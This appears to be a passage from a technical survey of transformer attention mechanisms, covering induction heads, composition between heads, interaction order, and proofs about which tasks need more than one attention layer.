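Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier text in the prompt. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during the same short period early in training when induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

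In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. There were no such ablations for the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for them was mainly the timing. Some induction heads in these models did more than copy. For example, when a text appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the corresponding word in another language.

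Later ablations gave more mixed results. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Given ten examples of a task, the models depended mainly on these heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that did not also rank among the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

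However, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Many function-vector heads also began as induction heads during training, so ablating heads after training would miss any earlier contribution from induction.

Whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more also depends on the architecture and the length of the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads hurt predictions more the later they came in the text, and eventually hurt them more than removing function-vector heads did. For learning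 from a few examples, function-vector heads remained more important in all three models.

### Measuring composition from the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for composition by comparing weight matrices, without running the model on any text. Their measure for values also works for queries and keys, with $W_{QK}$ in place of the later head's OV circuit:

$$\text{Q-composition: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^\top W^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert\, \lVert W^{h_1} \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{K-composition: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK} W^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert\, \lVert W^{h_1} \rVert}$$

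Here $W^{h_1}$ is the OV circuit of the earlier head. Random matrices also score above zero, so the average score of random matrices of the same shape was subtracted from each score.

The original diagram of a two-layer model, which was affected by a software bug, showed only one significant kind of connection, K-composition between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. To save time, the code multiplied the matrices in a different order. This kind of reordering preserves some properties of a product, including its eigenvalues, but can change its norm. As a result, the code in effect measured whether the induction head's query used the same directions that the earlier head moved data into. That quantity is high for induction heads and hides most other composition.

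In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. So the model's induction heads are more complex than the basic version, and the original finding of a single connection no longer holds.

Even with correct code, the measure can give a misleading ranking. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) applied it to another two-layer model. They expected strong K-composition between the top induction head and each of two previous-token heads, but only one pair scored highly, and many unrelated pairs also had fairly high scores. They attribute this to the measure giving extra weight to the few directions that the matrices amplify most.

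Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and measures only how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. It picked out both expected pairs and no others. In the smallest GPT-2, the two measures broadly agreed across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19, so researchers who look only at the strongest connections would get quite different lists depending on which measure they used.

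Merullo and colleagues split heads into 64 components to reduce the noise. They found clear signals for the cases of Q- and V-composition they studied, but not for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. A model's weights show only that one head could read another's output. Whether it does so on a given text also depends on where both heads attend, so testing the connection requires intervening in a running model.

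### Indirect object identification

The sentence about John and Mary provides such a test for Q-composition in the smallest GPT-2. It is an example of a task called indirect object identification. Inhibition heads receive the signal about the repeated name and write their output at the final position, where a later mover head uses it to compute its query. The mover head then attends less to the first "John" and copies "Mary".

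Merullo and colleagues measured this effect as the mover head's attention weight on "Mary" minus its weight on the first "John". They removed the single component with the highest composition score from each inhibition head, which usually lowered the difference by 7–14%. In a stronger intervention, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along the direction one component writes to. Changing the vector's length and sign was enough to switch the mover head's attention from one name to the other.

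The vector contained no information about either name. Its effect depended on the order of the names: one sign suppressed attention to the first name and the opposite sign to the second. A reader of the mover head's attention map would see a high weight on "Mary" but could not tell from the map that the second "John" had caused it.

The two-layer model that Adhikari trained on the same task is small enough that one can remove each kind of composition completely. It has vectors of 8 dimensions and no MLPs or normalisation, and with six names there are only 60 possible inputs. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output not only from the input to the second head's values but also, in separate tests, from the input to its queries and its keys:

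| Composition removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | about 100% |
| V-composition | about 93% |
| K-composition | about 27% |

The abstract attributes the model's use of the first layer mainly to "query-key interactions", but these results point to queries and values. The drops add up to far more than 100% because the model needs several kinds of composition at once. It must attend to the right position and also have the required content in the values, and neither helps without the other.

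Guessing between the two names would be right half the time. Without Q-composition, the second head lost the first layer's signal and failed almost every time, which is worse than guessing. It may have consistently attended to the wrong place.

### Three ways to misread an attention map

Elhage and colleagues used the three kinds of composition to classify the errors in reading attention weights as influence. Such a reading takes a high weight from one position to another to mean that the token at the second position influenced the output at the first. They argue that in attention-only models this works for heads that act in isolation, and that each kind of composition can make it fail:

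- **V-composition:** The attended position passes on content from elsewhere. In the running example, position 3 attended mostly to position 2, but much of what it received there came from token 1.
- **K-composition:** An earlier head has changed what the attended position matches. An induction head attends to B because of the A before it.
- **Q-composition:** An earlier head has changed what the attending position matches. The mover head in GPT-2 attends to "Mary" because of a signal about the second "John".

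In V-composition, two heads chained through their values act as one virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to one head in this way because they change the attention weights themselves. An induction head's attention map can therefore show which token it copied without showing which token made it attend there.

Even in a single head, a high attention weight has little effect if the value vector at that position is small. Induction heads often attend to the start marker when they find no match, and move almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore also drew maps in which they multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. These maps account for how much a head moves, but they don't show any of the three kinds of composition. This classification also leaves out MLPs, which can transform content between heads.

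Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, can miss the same token. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends very confidently, a small change to the key hardly affects its attention. In the five-token example, the weight on B changes by about 0.025 (0.974 × 0.026) per unit of attention score, compared with 0.25 when the weight is one half. A gradient-based measure would therefore assign little influence to the earlier A, even though replacing that token would cut the weight on B from 97% to 20%.

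## What order of interaction do stacked layers produce?

Boué calls the result of two stacked layers third-order, but whether this means that three tokens interact depends on the definition of "order". Researchers use the word for at least three different numbers: the number of positions on a path, the polynomial degree (how many embeddings a term multiplies together), and the interaction order (the number of distinct tokens in a term that cannot be split into a sum of terms with fewer tokens). For example, the product $x_1^2 x_2$ has degree 3 but interaction order 2, because it involves only two distinct tokens.

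The interaction order is the most important thing to know when working out which tokens influenced an output. If the order is 1, each token has its own effect and the effects add up. If it is higher, part of the output comes from groups of tokens and not from any single token.

### Measuring what tokens do together

Let $f(T)$ be the output of a model, say one logit, when only the tokens in the set $T$ are present. The interaction of a set $S$ is

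$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works it out for two tokens, where it gives $f(12) - f(1) - f(2) + f(\varnothing)$. This is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members. For three tokens it becomes

$$I(123) = f(123) - f(12) - f(13) - f(23) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) - f(\varnothing)$$

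The interaction order of $f$ is the size of the largest set whose interaction is not zero.

Suppose the output is a three-token AND, which is 1 if all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Only the first term of the formula is nonzero, so $I(123) = 1$, and each individual token and each pair has an interaction of 0. If the output instead counts the tokens present, it depends on all three tokens, but the formula gives $I(123) = 3 - 2 - 2 - 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 - 0 = 0$, and the output's order is 1.

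*Learning to Understand* (2024) applies the transform to words in a sentence. The word "impress" gets a positive score by itself, while the double negative shows up as an interaction between "never" and "fails".

Summing $I(T)$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$ gives back the output $f(S)$. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this to show that adding a token to a context changes the output by the sum of all interactions that include the new token and otherwise involve only tokens already there. In the AND example, adding token 3 changes nothing if only token 1 is present, but raises the output by 1 if tokens 1 and 2 are present. When the order is 1, adding a token has the same effect in every context.

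Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention*, instead write the output as a sum of products of tokens, each +1 or −1, and define the order as the number of tokens in the longest product. For tokens with two possible values, this gives the same order as the Möbius formula, because going from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 only shifts and rescales each variable. The change of values does alter the shorter products. The AND has a single nonzero interaction in the Möbius version, but with ±1 values it equals $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)(1+x_3)/8$, which expands into eight products with equal coefficients. The score for a particular group of tokens therefore depends on how one defines an absent token. Unless stated otherwise, an absent token here is one whose embedding is zero.

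### A longer path is not an interaction

Take the running example with its skip connections, and freeze both attention matrices. Let the output be the sum of the three coordinates at position 3. The tokens then contribute 0.88, 1.56 and 1.56, and the three-token interaction is

$$4.00 - (2.44 + 2.44 + 3.12) + (0.88 + 1.56 + 1.56) - 0 = 0$$

The pairwise interactions are also zero. The path from position 1 through position 2 to position 3 carries 0.56 times the embedding of token 1. If we set the embedding of token 2 to zero and keep the weights fixed, this path still carries the same vector.

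With frozen attention, a stack of attention layers has an interaction order of 1, whether it has two layers or 96. Multiplying attention weights makes paths longer without making tokens interact. If the weights never depended on the input, as in a simplified design called factored attention, and nothing nonlinear came between the layers, the product would be another fixed matrix.

An MLP can create interactions between tokens even when the attention weights are fixed. If a position attends to three tokens with a weight of 1/3 each, and each token has a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent, then the head's output $h$ is a third of the number of tokens present. A single MLP unit that computes $\max(0,\, 3h - 2)$ outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, which is a three-token AND. The MLP still works on one position at a time, but the vector at that position now combines information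 from all three tokens. Before the first attention layer, it would contain information from only one.

The number of tokens an MLP can make interact depends on its nonlinear function. Squaring a mixture $a + b + c$ produces squares and products of two tokens, but never $abc$. In an MLP that raises each entry to the power $r$, each nonlinear step multiplies the degree by $r$, so a network with $L$ weight matrices has degree $r^{L-1}$, as *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) notes. The function in the AND example has a kink, so it isn't a polynomial and this limit doesn't apply. Normalisation can also make tokens interact, because it divides a mixture by a factor that depends on everything in the mixture.

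The other source of interaction is that attention weights depend on the tokens. Boué's formula includes this dependence, since its weights are functions of the input, but counting the summation signs does not reveal it.

### Counting tokens when there is no softmax

The effect of the weights is easiest to count if we drop the softmax and use the raw scores as weights. This variant goes by the names linear attention and lightning attention, and its cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Leaving out constants, a head's output is

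$$h_i = \sum_j \left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right) W x_j$$

where $W$ is the OV circuit. Each term contains $x_i$ once, in the query, and $x_j$ twice, in the key and the value. The output is therefore a polynomial of degree 3, but no term has more than two distinct tokens.

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, counted which products of three factors one layer can produce. If each of three tokens is a single number, there are ten such products, and one layer can produce all of them except $x_1 x_2 x_3$. For longer texts and larger embeddings, the missing products are again exactly those with three different tokens, and they soon become the great majority. With 100 tokens of one number each, their formula shows that a layer can produce only about 6% of all cubic products.

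A second layer multiplies three outputs of the first layer, each of degree 3, which gives degree 9. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) state in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that the output has degree $3^L$ after $L$ layers.

This degree can be higher than the number of distinct tokens in a term, because a term can repeat a token. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats the degree as a number of tokens when it compares attention with Mamba, a model built from state-space layers. This is nearly right for a Mamba layer, whose longest term multiplies every token in the sequence and repeats only a few. For attention, it overstates the number of tokens. In the paper's own formula for one head, each term has the form $x_j^2 x_i$, which has degree 3 but contains at most two distinct tokens.

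A short calculation gives the correct maximum. Let $m(L)$ be the largest number of distinct tokens in any term after $L$ layers. Before the first layer each vector holds only its own token, so $m(0) = 1$. The next layer multiplies the vector at position $i$, which supplies the query, by two copies of the vector at position $j$, which supply the key and the value. Each of the three factors can involve up to $m(L)$ tokens. But every term in the vector at $j$ includes token $j$ itself, because each layer multiplies in a query from that position. The key and the value therefore always have at least one token in common, and

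$$m(L+1) = 3\,m(L) - 1$$

This gives 2 tokens after one layer, 5 after two and 14 after three, or $(3^L+1)/2$ in general.

The 5 corresponds to five particular positions. A second-layer score involves four of them, as the expansion of Q- and K-composition showed. The value at the source adds a fifth, because the source can pass on content from a different token than the one that shaped its key.

| Token | Role in the term | Times it occurs |
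|---|---|---|
| $i$ | Destination | 1 |
| $k$ | Read by $i$ in layer 1, used in the query | 2 |
| $j$ | Source in layer 2 | 2 |
| $m$ | Read by $j$ in layer 1, used in the key | 2 |
| $n$ | Read by $j$ in layer 1, used in the value | 2 |

The occurrences add up to 9, the degree after two layers. Henry and colleagues' closed formula for the whole network agrees with this count. For $L$ layers, it sums over $(3^L-1)/2$ positions besides the destination, which is 1, 4 and 13 for one, two and three layers. Each of these positions occurs twice and the destination occurs once, for a total of $3^L$ occurrences.

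The three ways of counting soon give very different numbers:

| Attention layers | Positions on a path | Polynomial degree | Most distinct tokens in a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 14 |
| 12 | 13 | 531,441 | 265,721 |

Boué's "third-order" is the table's entry for two layers in the column for positions on a path. As a count of interacting tokens, it is too low even for this simplified attention, provided the text has at least five tokens. Skip connections and additional heads add terms, but none with more tokens than the maximum in the table.

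Cohen-Karlik and colleagues argue that the number of layers linear attention requires grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens to be multiplied together. This main conclusion still holds after the correction, because counting distinct tokens instead of degree adds at most one layer.

MLPs raise both the degree and the number of distinct tokens. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) considers layers of linear attention followed by an MLP that can multiply two coordinates of a vector. Attention triples the degree and the MLP doubles it, so $D$ layers reach a degree of at most $6^D$. The MLP multiplies two terms from the same position, which share that position's token, so the same argument as before gives a maximum of 3 distinct tokens after one such layer and 15 after two.

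These are all upper limits. A model has a lower order if its weights make a term vanish, and a term that involves many tokens may be too small to matter.

### What the softmax changes

With the softmax restored, interactions within one attention layer are no longer limited to two tokens. Suppose a position attends to two tokens with equal scores, and their values are 1 and 0. Each token gets a weight of 1/2, so the output is 1/2. If we add a third token with the same score and a value of 0, all three weights become 1/3 and the output falls to 1/3. The third token adds nothing to the output directly and doesn't change the first token's score or value, but it reduces the first token's contribution by lowering its weight.

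The Möbius formula shows that this is a genuine three-token interaction. The calculation removes absent tokens from the softmax, as masking would, and sets the output to 0 when no tokens are present.

| Tokens present | Output | Interaction of this set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, or 3, or both | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If we add more tokens with the same score and a value of 0, any set of $k$ tokens that includes the first has an interaction of magnitude $1/k$, positive when $k$ is odd and negative when $k$ is even. A head that attends to 1,000 tokens in this way has an interaction order of 1,000.

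The numbers depend on how one removes a token. Replacing it with a filler token that has the same score and a value of 0 would hide the interaction, because the softmax denominator would stay the same. A filler with a different score would not hide it, because the output contains the reciprocal of a sum over all the tokens, and one can't split that reciprocal into terms that each depend on only some of them.

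A series expansion makes this visible. If all scores are close to zero, the total in the softmax is $n + u$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $u$ is a small sum with one part per token. Its reciprocal is

$$\frac{1}{n+u} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{u}{n} + \frac{u^2}{n^2} - \cdots\right)$$

The square of $u$ contains products of two tokens' parts, the cube contains products of three, and the series continues indefinitely. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, truncates this expansion at a fixed degree, which gives a polynomial, and notes that the full softmax function is generally not a polynomial. So $3^L$ has no direct counterpart in an ordinary transformer.

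This contradicts two statements in the literature. Xu and colleagues, in the paper on quantum attention, write that the output of one softmax layer has degree at most 2 and can represent only interactions of order 2 or less. That is false under their own definition too, once the scores depend on the tokens. (Their theorem that a single layer of limited size can't solve certain matching tasks is a separate claim.) Cohen-Karlik and colleagues grant that the softmax is not a low-degree polynomial, but they approximate the exponential by one and set the division aside as mere normalisation. They therefore still call the layer pairwise, with a maximum degree that doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. In the example above all scores are equal, so the interaction comes entirely from the division.

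Degree is still useful in a softmax model, but for a different purpose, finding where a deep layer's influence begins. Konda studied stacks of single-head softmax layers without masks, MLPs or skip connections. When the output is expanded around zero, the last layer's scores first make a difference at degree 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four. When the vectors at all positions nearly agree, each layer passes on the differences between them only at third order, much like the cubing in Dong and colleagues' proof. A deep layer can therefore take part in interactions of very high degree that are almost too weak to detect. Skip connections carry the differences past each layer, so one shouldn't expect the same weakness in a full transformer.

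### What "pairwise" still describes

Calling a single attention layer pairwise is correct for its scores, and for each token's contribution before the softmax divides by the total. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, show how much this already covers. They consider outputs of the form

$$y_i = \sum_j g(t_i, t_j)\, w(t_j)$$

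where $g$ measures how strongly token $t_j$ affects token $t_i$, and $w$ gives the form the effect takes. One layer of linear attention can represent every function of this kind exactly if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. One of their examples is a group of moving agents, where each agent loses a point for every other agent it collides with. The total for an agent is a sum over pairs, however many agents there are. For effects that require three or more tokens at once, they propose a separate module, HyperAttention.

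The softmax adds interactions among all the tokens, but only of a restricted kind. When a further token enters the total, it shrinks every existing contribution by the same factor and then adds its own. In the example, the third token reduced the first two weights from 1/2 to 1/3, and their ratio stayed at 1. In general, the ratio of two weights in the same row is

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik})$$

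which in the first layer depends on the tokens at $i$, $j$ and $k$ and on no others.

In long texts, the common factor may hardly change. If a position spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, adding one more lowers each weight by about 0.1%. Treating the total as a constant is then a fair approximation, and it leaves a sum of pairwise terms. *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (Zucker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model of this form, in which each token's output is an average of pairwise functions. The average divides by the number of other tokens instead of by a total that depends on what those tokens are. The approximation is poor when one token takes most of the attention. In the five-token induction example, masking B would raise the weight of each remaining token from 0.007 to 0.25.

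One softmax layer can already involve every token it reads. In that example, the second layer also lets the earlier A change the ratio of the induction head's weights on B and C. With that A in place, the weight on B is about 148 times the weight on C. Replacing it with D makes the two weights equal, although the tokens at B, at C and at the final position stay the same. In a first-layer head, changing a fourth token could not alter this ratio.

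## Which tasks need more than one attention layer?

If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues trace this error to the way the head's effect factors. Write $a$ for the attended token ("keep"), $b$ for the current token ("in" or "at") and $c$ for a possible next token. The head then changes the logit of $c$ by a product of two functions of pairs:

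$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Here $f_1$ is the attention weight, and $f_2$ is what the OV circuit adds at full attention. Suppose "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4, and that the OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay":

| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Other numbers would change the ratio between the two columns, but the ratio would still be the same in both rows. A second head solves the problem, because one head can attend to "keep" only from "in" and promote "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and promotes "bay". So one layer can handle such phrases if it has enough heads. For harder tasks, researchers therefore ask how large a single layer would have to be, and whether a few small layers could do the same work.

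### Matching pairs and triples

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks in which every token is a whole number. In pair matching, a position should output 1 if its number and some number in the sequence add up to a multiple of a fixed $M$. In triple matching, it should output 1 if its number and two others add up to a multiple of $M$.

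One head with only three components per query and key solves pair matching. It places each number $x$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi x/M$, and chooses queries and keys whose dot product is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

This score equals 1 for a match and less for anything else. With $M = 10$, the numbers 3 and 7 score 1, while 3 and 6 score about 0.81. If the head multiplies all scores by 50, the 7 gets about 14,000 times the weight of the 6. An extra blank token can receive the attention when there is no match.

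Triple matching is much harder for a single layer. Let $N$ be the number of tokens, $H$ the number of heads, $m$ the number of components per head and $p$ the number of bits per component. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer fails on long texts unless $mpH$ grows at least as fast as $N/\log\log N$, almost in proportion to the length. This holds even if the MLPs before and after the layer can compute any function of a single position.

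The proof relies on a known fact about communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of items chosen from $n$ possibilities, and want to know whether the lists share an item. In the worst case, they must exchange at least $n$ bits. A small layer that solved triple matching would let them get by with fewer, as a simplified version of the argument shows:

1. Number the items from 2 upwards. Alice writes the number $k$ for every item $k$ on her list, and Bob writes $M-1-k$ for every item $k$ on his. Both fill their unused places with 1s, and the text ends with another 1.
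2. Since $1 + k + (M-1-k) = M$, the final 1 belongs to a matching triple if the lists share an item. If $M$ is large enough, no other combination works.
3. A head's output at the final position is a weighted sum of values divided by a total. Both are sums over tokens, so Alice can work out her tokens' share without knowing Bob's.
4. She sends Bob these partial sums, which take about $mpH$ bits for all heads together. Bob adds his own and reads off the answer. If $mpH$ is much smaller than $n$, they have used too few bits, which is impossible.

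This argument doesn't apply to pair matching, because Alice can check by herself whether any of her numbers matches the final one and then tell Bob the result with one bit.

Two small layers can solve the texts in this simplified proof. The first layer matches each of Alice's numbers with another number that brings the sum to $M-1$, if there is one. The second layer checks at the final token whether the first found any such pair. This works because the final number is always 1, so the other two must always add up to $M-1$. In the general task, the sum required of the other two numbers depends on the number at each position.

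Higher precision doesn't remove the one-layer limit. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for layers that calculate with infinitely many digits. Alice could then pack her whole list into one number, so counting bits no longer works. Their proof treats one half of the text as settings for how the layer responds to the other half. A layer with few components, few heads and a small output MLP can produce only a limited variety of responses, and triple matching requires more than that. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on quantum attention, extend the original bound from triples to groups of any fixed size above two.

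### Induction and function composition

A small single layer also fails at induction, as *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) reports. A variant of the same argument shows why. It uses a text in which every second token is a bit, either 0 or 1. Each bit follows a dash, except for one that follows an A, and the text ends with another A. The induction task is to find the bit after the earlier A.

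Suppose Alice knows the bits and Bob knows where the earlier A is. In a single layer, the key and value at each bit depend only on that bit and its position, so Alice's partial sums are the same wherever the A is. Bob could use these sums to recover any of the bits, so the sums must encode all of the bits. A two-layer model avoids this requirement because its previous-token head copies the A to the next position before the second layer computes its keys.

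One-layer models can imitate induction in special cases. Elhage and colleagues found heads that help with names such as "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Such a head attends from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". The head learned this link in training, so it can't do the same for an arbitrary pair of tokens.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) gives a one-layer bound with explicit constants, which makes it possible to check when such results affect real models. The task is to calculate almost exactly how often each symbol has followed the most recent few symbols. For a sequence of length $T$ and a model with $d$ embedding dimensions, one layer can succeed only if

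$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge \frac{T}{3}$$

For a GPT-3 layer with 16 bits per number, the left side is about 200,000, so the bound rules out a single layer of that size only for sequences longer than about 600,000 tokens.

Function composition means applying one lookup to the result of another. If Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada, a model must combine the two facts to find Sam's country. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one layer must fail at this in some cases when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Two layers are enough for this task, according to Kozachinskiy and colleagues.

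A harder task is composing relations, in which each item can link to many others. An example is deciding whether each pair of researchers has a common co-author. One small layer can't do this either, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues see no way to do it with any fixed number of ordinary layers.

### Eight lookups in five layers

A transformer can follow a long chain of lookups with fewer layers than lookups. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for a chain of $k$ lookups, with one head per layer and a number of dimensions that doesn't grow with the text. One lookup is ordinary induction and takes two layers. Five layers are enough for eight to fifteen lookups.

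Consider this text:

H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B X A

Starting from the final A, each step finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. The chain runs from A to B, C, D and so on, and reaches I after eight steps. All positions work in parallel:

| Layer | What each position finds | Result at the final A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The previous token | X |
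| 2 | The letter one step ahead | B |
| 3 | The letter two steps ahead | C |
| 4 | The letter four steps ahead | E |
| 5 | The letter eight steps ahead | I |

By the end of layer 2, the final A stores the position of B, and B stores the position of C. In layer 3, the final A attends to B and copies C and its position. C gets E in the same way in that layer, so the final A can copy E from C in layer 4. By the end of layer 4, E has I, four steps further on, and the final A copies it in layer 5. Each layer after the second doubles the reach, because the position being attended to already reaches as many steps ahead as the one attending to it. In layer 5 the final A attends only to E, even though changing any link in the chain could change the answer.

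Sanford and colleagues also argue that small models can't do much better. If a widely used conjecture in distributed computing is true, the depth they need grows at least in proportion to $\log k$ when the chain is long. The conjecture concerns how many rounds of communication it takes to distinguish one large ring of connected points from two rings half its size.

Recurrent networks, including Mamba, can't use the doubling trick efficiently. They need at least $k$ layers, or a memory that grows almost in proportion to the text's length for a fixed $k$. Similarly, one-layer transformers that write out intermediate results (chain of thought) need to write at least $k$ intermediate tokens unless the layer is very large.

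### Chained retrieval in trained models

Training may not find a suitable set of weights even if one exists. Sanford and colleagues therefore trained transformers with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 lookups, in texts of 100 tokens with an alphabet of four letters. Each additional layer roughly doubled the longest chain a model could follow. Four layers handled up to four lookups, five handled eight and six handled 16. The attention matrices also closely matched intermediate steps of the theoretical solution.

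In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) found that whether models learn the task depends on how they are trained. Muşat trained 64 models with one to eight layers to output only the end of each chain, and none learned chains of even three steps. Another 64 models, trained to output every intermediate result as well, could learn chains of five steps if they had enough layers. Later steps required more layers, and in every run the models learned the steps in order. Sanford and colleagues' training data mixed short and long chains, which may have helped in the same way.

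Muşat also derived a minimum depth of $\log_3(2D)$ layers for $D$ steps, assuming that a position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then copies everything there. For five steps, the minimum is three layers, while Sanford and colleagues' construction uses four. The bound is rather loose, since it gives a minimum of one layer for one step, but induction in a small model takes two.

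Trained models don't always use as few layers as they could. In a 24-layer model that learned four steps, heads in layers 14 and 21 first formed an induction circuit. Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then emerged one after another, each extending the chain by reusing the earlier ones. The model used five layers, one more than the doubling method needs.

Large language models can follow such chains without special training. Muşat gave several of them questions such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" and asked for the answer without written steps. The models were almost always right for chains of up to five equations.

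### When doubling fails

The doubling trick requires each position to compute its own next step before the final token retrieves the result. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that prevents this. The text lists several functions first and the query last. Each function takes two inputs, the previous function's result and a new number from the query. With a causal mask, the positions that store the functions can't attend to the query, so they can't compute any steps in advance.

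For this task, Chen and colleagues proved that the size of a model with $L$ layers must grow as a power of the text length to compose $L$ functions, while a small model with $L+1$ layers can do it. Their result was the first such lower bound for models with more than one layer that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Without the causal mask, the number of layers need only grow with $\log L$, because every position can read the query and doubling works again.

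However, the result is a very weak limit on models of realistic size. It covers models in which the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the number of bits is at most $N^{2^{-4L}}$, which is about 2.4 for one layer and a million tokens. The theorem shows that no fixed-size model with $L$ layers can solve the task at every length, but it does not show that current models fail at the lengths people use.

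Triple matching may be hard at any fixed depth. In their 2023 paper, Sanford and colleagues conjectured that every multi-layer transformer that solves it must have a depth, width, embedding dimension or precision that grows as a power of the text length. They gave a heuristic argument for this, and no proof or refutation has turned up since. Chen and colleagues explain that a proof would be difficult because, for models without a causal mask, a lower bound this strong would also be a breakthrough on the limits of logic circuits, a problem still unsolved after decades of work. Their own proof avoids this obstacle by using the mask, but the conjecture concerns models without one.

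Sanford and colleagues doubt that language often requires triple matching in its pure form. A model can link a subject, a verb and an object by combining two of them first and then adding the third. The three are also usually close together. Two small layers are enough if two of the three numbers must be neighbours, because the first layer can add each neighbouring pair and the second can match the sums. If all three must lie within a fixed distance of each other, one layer is enough.

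### Layers that score triples directly

Several research groups have changed attention so that one layer can compare three tokens at once. The most direct version gives a weight to every pair of source positions $j$ and $l$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j,l} A_{ijl}\, (v_j \odot v'_l), \qquad A_{ijl} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j,l}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_c q_{i,c}\, k_{j,c}\, k'_{l,c}\right)$$

Each token has two keys and two values, $c$ runs over their components, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Clift and colleagues introduced this as 2-simplicial attention, also known as third-order attention, in work presented in 2020, and Roy and colleagues implemented and tested it in 2025. One such head solves triple matching, because the cosine of a sum of three angles is a sum of four products, each with one factor per angle. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a text of 10,000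 tokens has $10^{12}$ triples, compared with $10^8$ pairs.

Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues proposed, reduces the cost by building the score from pairs:

$$s_{ijl} = f_i \cdot g_j + g_j \cdot h_l + h_l \cdot f_i$$

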